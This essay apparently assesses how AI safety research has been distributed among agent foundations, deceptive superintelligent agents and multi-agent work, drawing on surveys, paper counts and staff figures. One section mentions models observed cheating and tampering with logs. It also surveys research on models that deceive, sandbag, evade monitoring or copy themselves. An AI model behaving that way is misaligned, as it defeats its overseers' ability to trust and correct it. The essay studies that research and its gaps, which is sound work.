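The earliest large count is *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), which used software to sort 3,201 pieces of writing on alignment into five clusters. Of these, 988 (about 31 per cent) fell into "alignment foundations" and 383 (about 12 per cent) into AI governance. Most of the foundations writing appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion website, so the figure shows how much people wrote there and may be a poor guide to how many people were doing the research.

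*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about training with human feedback and 19 were about the inner workings of models. Two were about "safety by design", a category that includes agent foundations, and none was mainly about interactions among AIs.

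That zero results partly from how they searched. They looked for certain words in titles and required the first author to work at one of the companies, unless the company's website listed the paper. This left out Melting Pot, a set of DeepMind tests for tendencies such as cooperation among agents. They also placed each paper in a single category and could not count unpublished research.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a series of annual surveys, provides a later and more detailed count. According to its *Methodology*, the team collected more than 3,000 links, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025, and sorted the relevant ones by research agenda. Excluding the entries for whole companies, the agendas have 772 listings in total. Ten of these are for agent foundations, and 65 are for theory of all kinds.

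The 2025 survey also has a new section called "Multi-agent first", with 62 listings. Only 24 are specifically about aligning several AIs. Another 25 are about how an AI can reflect many people's values, practices or institutions. The remaining 13 are about aligning something other than a single agent, such as an institution that uses AI or a whole economy.

The same work can appear under several agendas, so the number of listings may exceed the number of papers. The survey also leaves out policy, strategy and misuse, and its compilers say it mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

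*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety that year. Eight of them worked at organisations in the agent foundations category, after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, and eleven worked at organisations in the multi-agent alignment category. Each organisation is assigned only one category, so anyone at Google DeepMind who studies multi-agent systems is counted as "miscellaneous". A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list missed Chinese groups and many academics.

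| What people counted | Agent foundations | Several AIs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing on alignment, to 2022 | 988, in a broad "foundations" cluster | No separate cluster | 3,201 |
| Papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | At most 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Listings of technical research, 2025 | 10 | 24 | 772 |
| Staff at safety organisations, 2025 | 8 | 11 | About 600 |

Funding is harder to compare. Shallow Review names funders but does not collate public funding figures. Delaney and colleagues mention one large sum for AI with formal guarantees of safety, £59 million from a British government agency. The funded programme relies on proofs, as much of agent foundations does, but it aims to build systems whose safety people can verify.

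The results also depend heavily on where people look and which categories they use. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 790 papers on alignment in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and kept 281 that were about text and had both a social and a technical focus. Someone who read only the Alignment Forum could easily miss this research. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, so it could not have revealed a shortage of work on many AIs.

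### Too much agent foundations?

The picture clearly caused much of the work on agent foundations. Yudkowsky was writing about self-improving AI well over a decade before MIRI's 2014 research plan, and MIRI justified the plan by the difficulty of controlling such a machine. One problem in this work, how an AI can trust a more intelligent successor, is urgent only if you expect AIs to build successors.

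The available mathematics also encouraged researchers to study a lone agent. Economists had already worked out how one ideal agent should choose, and AIXI gave researchers an exact design to criticise, but that design covered only an agent with no equals.

Defenders answer that agent foundations was always small, and the staff figures support them. The eight people still working on it in 2025 were about 1 per cent of technical safety staff, and adding the ten listed for MIRI's former team would have raised the share to only about 3 per cent. But writing on foundations made up nearly a third of what the 2022 study collected from the forum.

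Even a small field can draw researchers away from a smaller one. Multi-agent alignment had a staff of eleven, which would have nearly doubled if MIRI's ten researchers had moved to it. But they might not have wanted to move, and some of MIRI's theory was already about several agents.

Agent foundations could also have had a disproportionate influence for its size because it came early. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, a forum version of the 2022 study, the foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work but remained "largely disconnected" from more applied research. If applied researchers had been working from these ideas, the links would probably be closer.

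By 2026, people could describe the field's influential work without starting from agent foundations. To find 94 influential papers, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) began with four about learning from human feedback or training an assistant, each with more than 1,000 citations. The researchers chose these four partly by their own judgement, so the choice is better evidence of reputation than of what most people in the field study.

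The criticism that safety researchers worked too much on agent foundations therefore fits one institute and one website until about 2022. It is wrong about safety research as a whole in 2025, when hardly anyone worked on agent foundations full time.

### Too much on superintelligent agents?

Much more research draws on the single-agent picture without using its mathematics. Ten of Shallow Review's agendas are about models that might deceive people, hide their abilities, evade monitoring, recognise tests or copy themselves, or about how to catch and contain such models. Together they have 107 listings. Five theoretical agendas on powerful agents, including agent foundations, add 39. These 146 listings are about 19 per cent of the total.

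Other people would also count all research on the inner workings of models, because researchers do it partly to catch deception. That would raise the share to about 42 per cent. But people also study how models work for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence, so the higher figure overstates the critics' case.

Some of these agendas inherited ideas from the picture. Shallow Review describes a scheming model as one that "covertly pursues a misaligned, long-term objective" while pretending to be aligned. Sable does this in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, and so does the seed AI that Bostrom described in 2014, before anyone could test a language model for it.

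*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the field's ideas spread through career advice and web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A student could encounter the picture in any of these before choosing a research topic, so it is plausible that the picture influenced careers. However, the same forums published Christiano's and Critch's accounts of catastrophe in which no single agent wins.

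Researchers now have another reason to study deceptive agents, because they have seen models cheat and tamper with logs. Someone who had never heard of a superintelligent takeover would still want to know when a company's software does this. The picture may explain why some people started this work early, but it is less needed to explain why the work continues.

The charge is stronger for academic writing on existential risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers, with at least two of the three reading each one. They found that the papers treated AI as a stand-alone, autonomous agent whose abilities keep increasing. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, politics and access to chips. Thorstad's paper on the limits to growth was one exception, and another compared AI beyond human control to the capitalist economy.

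How they searched partly explains the result. They looked for papers that mentioned AI together with "human extinction" or similar phrases, or that discussed "rogue AI", so they were likely to find papers about rogue agents. They excluded blogs and forums, where Christiano and Critch had published, and they searched in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Even so, a paper about human extinction could discuss who owns the chips, and almost none of the papers they found did.

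As defenders point out, the founders of the field did discuss rival scenarios. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, Yudkowsky treated many AIs as the harder case in 2001, and Bostrom's singleton could be a government. But describing a scenario in a chapter takes much less work than figuring out how to prevent it, which may take years. MIRI's research plan began that work with a single agent.

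Bareis and colleagues argue that resources spent on one possible future must come from other futures or from present problems. That would follow if total resources were fixed, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Fear of superintelligent agents may have brought in people who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI.

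Much of the growth was in policy, governance and advocacy, where staff rose from about 100 to 500. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300. These increases are good evidence that the picture did not confine everyone to technical work on agents. They are weaker evidence that people turned to other dangers, because the 500 include staff at Pause AI and MIRI, some of whom want governments to prevent the takeover that the picture describes. The 500 may also be too high, since it includes 25 people from one institute where a researcher guessed that only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

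The charge is largely right for peer-reviewed writing on existential risk, where the lone agent nearly defined the subject, but exaggerated for technical safety research. Deceptive or powerful agents were the subject of perhaps a fifth of the listings in 2025. That share is reasonable if such agents are among the main dangers, but too large if they are very unlikely.

### Too much on single systems?

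The imbalance between work on single systems and work on groups is much larger. Work specifically on several AIs accounted for none of the company papers, about 3 per cent of the 2025 listings and about 2 per cent of the staff. Even if the true share were three times as high, it would still be small.

The way companies make money explains much of this. They train a model, sell access to it and take the blame when it fails. Delaney and colleagues point out that people can usually trace a single system's failure to its developer, but may not know whom to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together. Regulators would also struggle to write rules for such cases. Both problems reduce a company's incentive to do the research.

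Safety research on single systems can also improve a product. Researchers first developed training with human feedback as a safety technique, and it later made chatbots more helpful to customers. Tomašev and colleagues list it, written constitutions and the monitoring of a model's reasoning among the methods designed with one powerful AI in mind. But a company that sells chatbots would want all three whether or not it expected a monolithic AGI.

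What these companies study influences what other researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared leading AI companies with six American universities, including MIT and Stanford. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than the universities did. Academics who build on the most cited work will therefore often start from a problem with a single model.

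The single-agent picture was probably not the main reason researchers paid little attention to groups of AIs. MIRI's researchers, including Yudkowsky, were among those who believed in it most strongly, yet they worked on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues also find that the habit of studying a lone agent is common across AI research in general.

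The picture may still have had an indirect effect. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of all three companies. If fear of a superintelligent agent was part of that motive, it helped to create companies that now favour work on single models. But other companies would probably have built large general models anyway, because one such model can do many jobs.

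The timing fits Hammond and colleagues' explanation better. Research on many AIs became more prominent as companies began to deploy agents that could interact. Shallow Review added its multi-agent section in 2025. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on research priorities, has sections on monitoring the AI ecosystem and on institutions for AI agents. Its companion report includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing agents. This interest grew while the single-agent picture was still popular, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book around that picture.

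Some of the interest came earlier. Allan Dafoe and other researchers published an agenda for "cooperative AI" in 2020, and by 2024 senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports such work. Shallow Review lists Google DeepMind and Coefficient Giving among the funders of research on multiple AIs, and both also fund many kinds of single-system research. Funders' tastes may have affected how much money research on multiple AIs received, but they did not prevent it from being funded.

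Defenders also argue that research on single systems is useful in any future. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree, since the safety of each individual agent is one of their four layers of protection. Some of this research involves several AIs. In debate, for example, two AIs criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues count debate as research on human feedback.

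This defence shows that the work is not wasted, but not how much of it is enough. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so each extra person adds less than the one before. With 97 researchers on single systems and 3 on interactions, total progress is √97 + √3, or about 11.6. If the two problems matter equally, an even split would give about 14.1, or 22 per cent more.

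But if single systems matter four times as much, the best split is about 94 to 6, and moving three people would improve the total by only a quarter of 1 per cent. So a share of 3 per cent could be a serious mistake or nearly right, depending on how much of the danger comes from interactions.

The incident at OpenAI is a reason to rate that danger higher than most researchers did in 2024, and fixing each system separately would not remove it, as Hammond and colleagues argued. So researchers have probably studied single systems too much, but the single-agent picture is only a small part of the reason.
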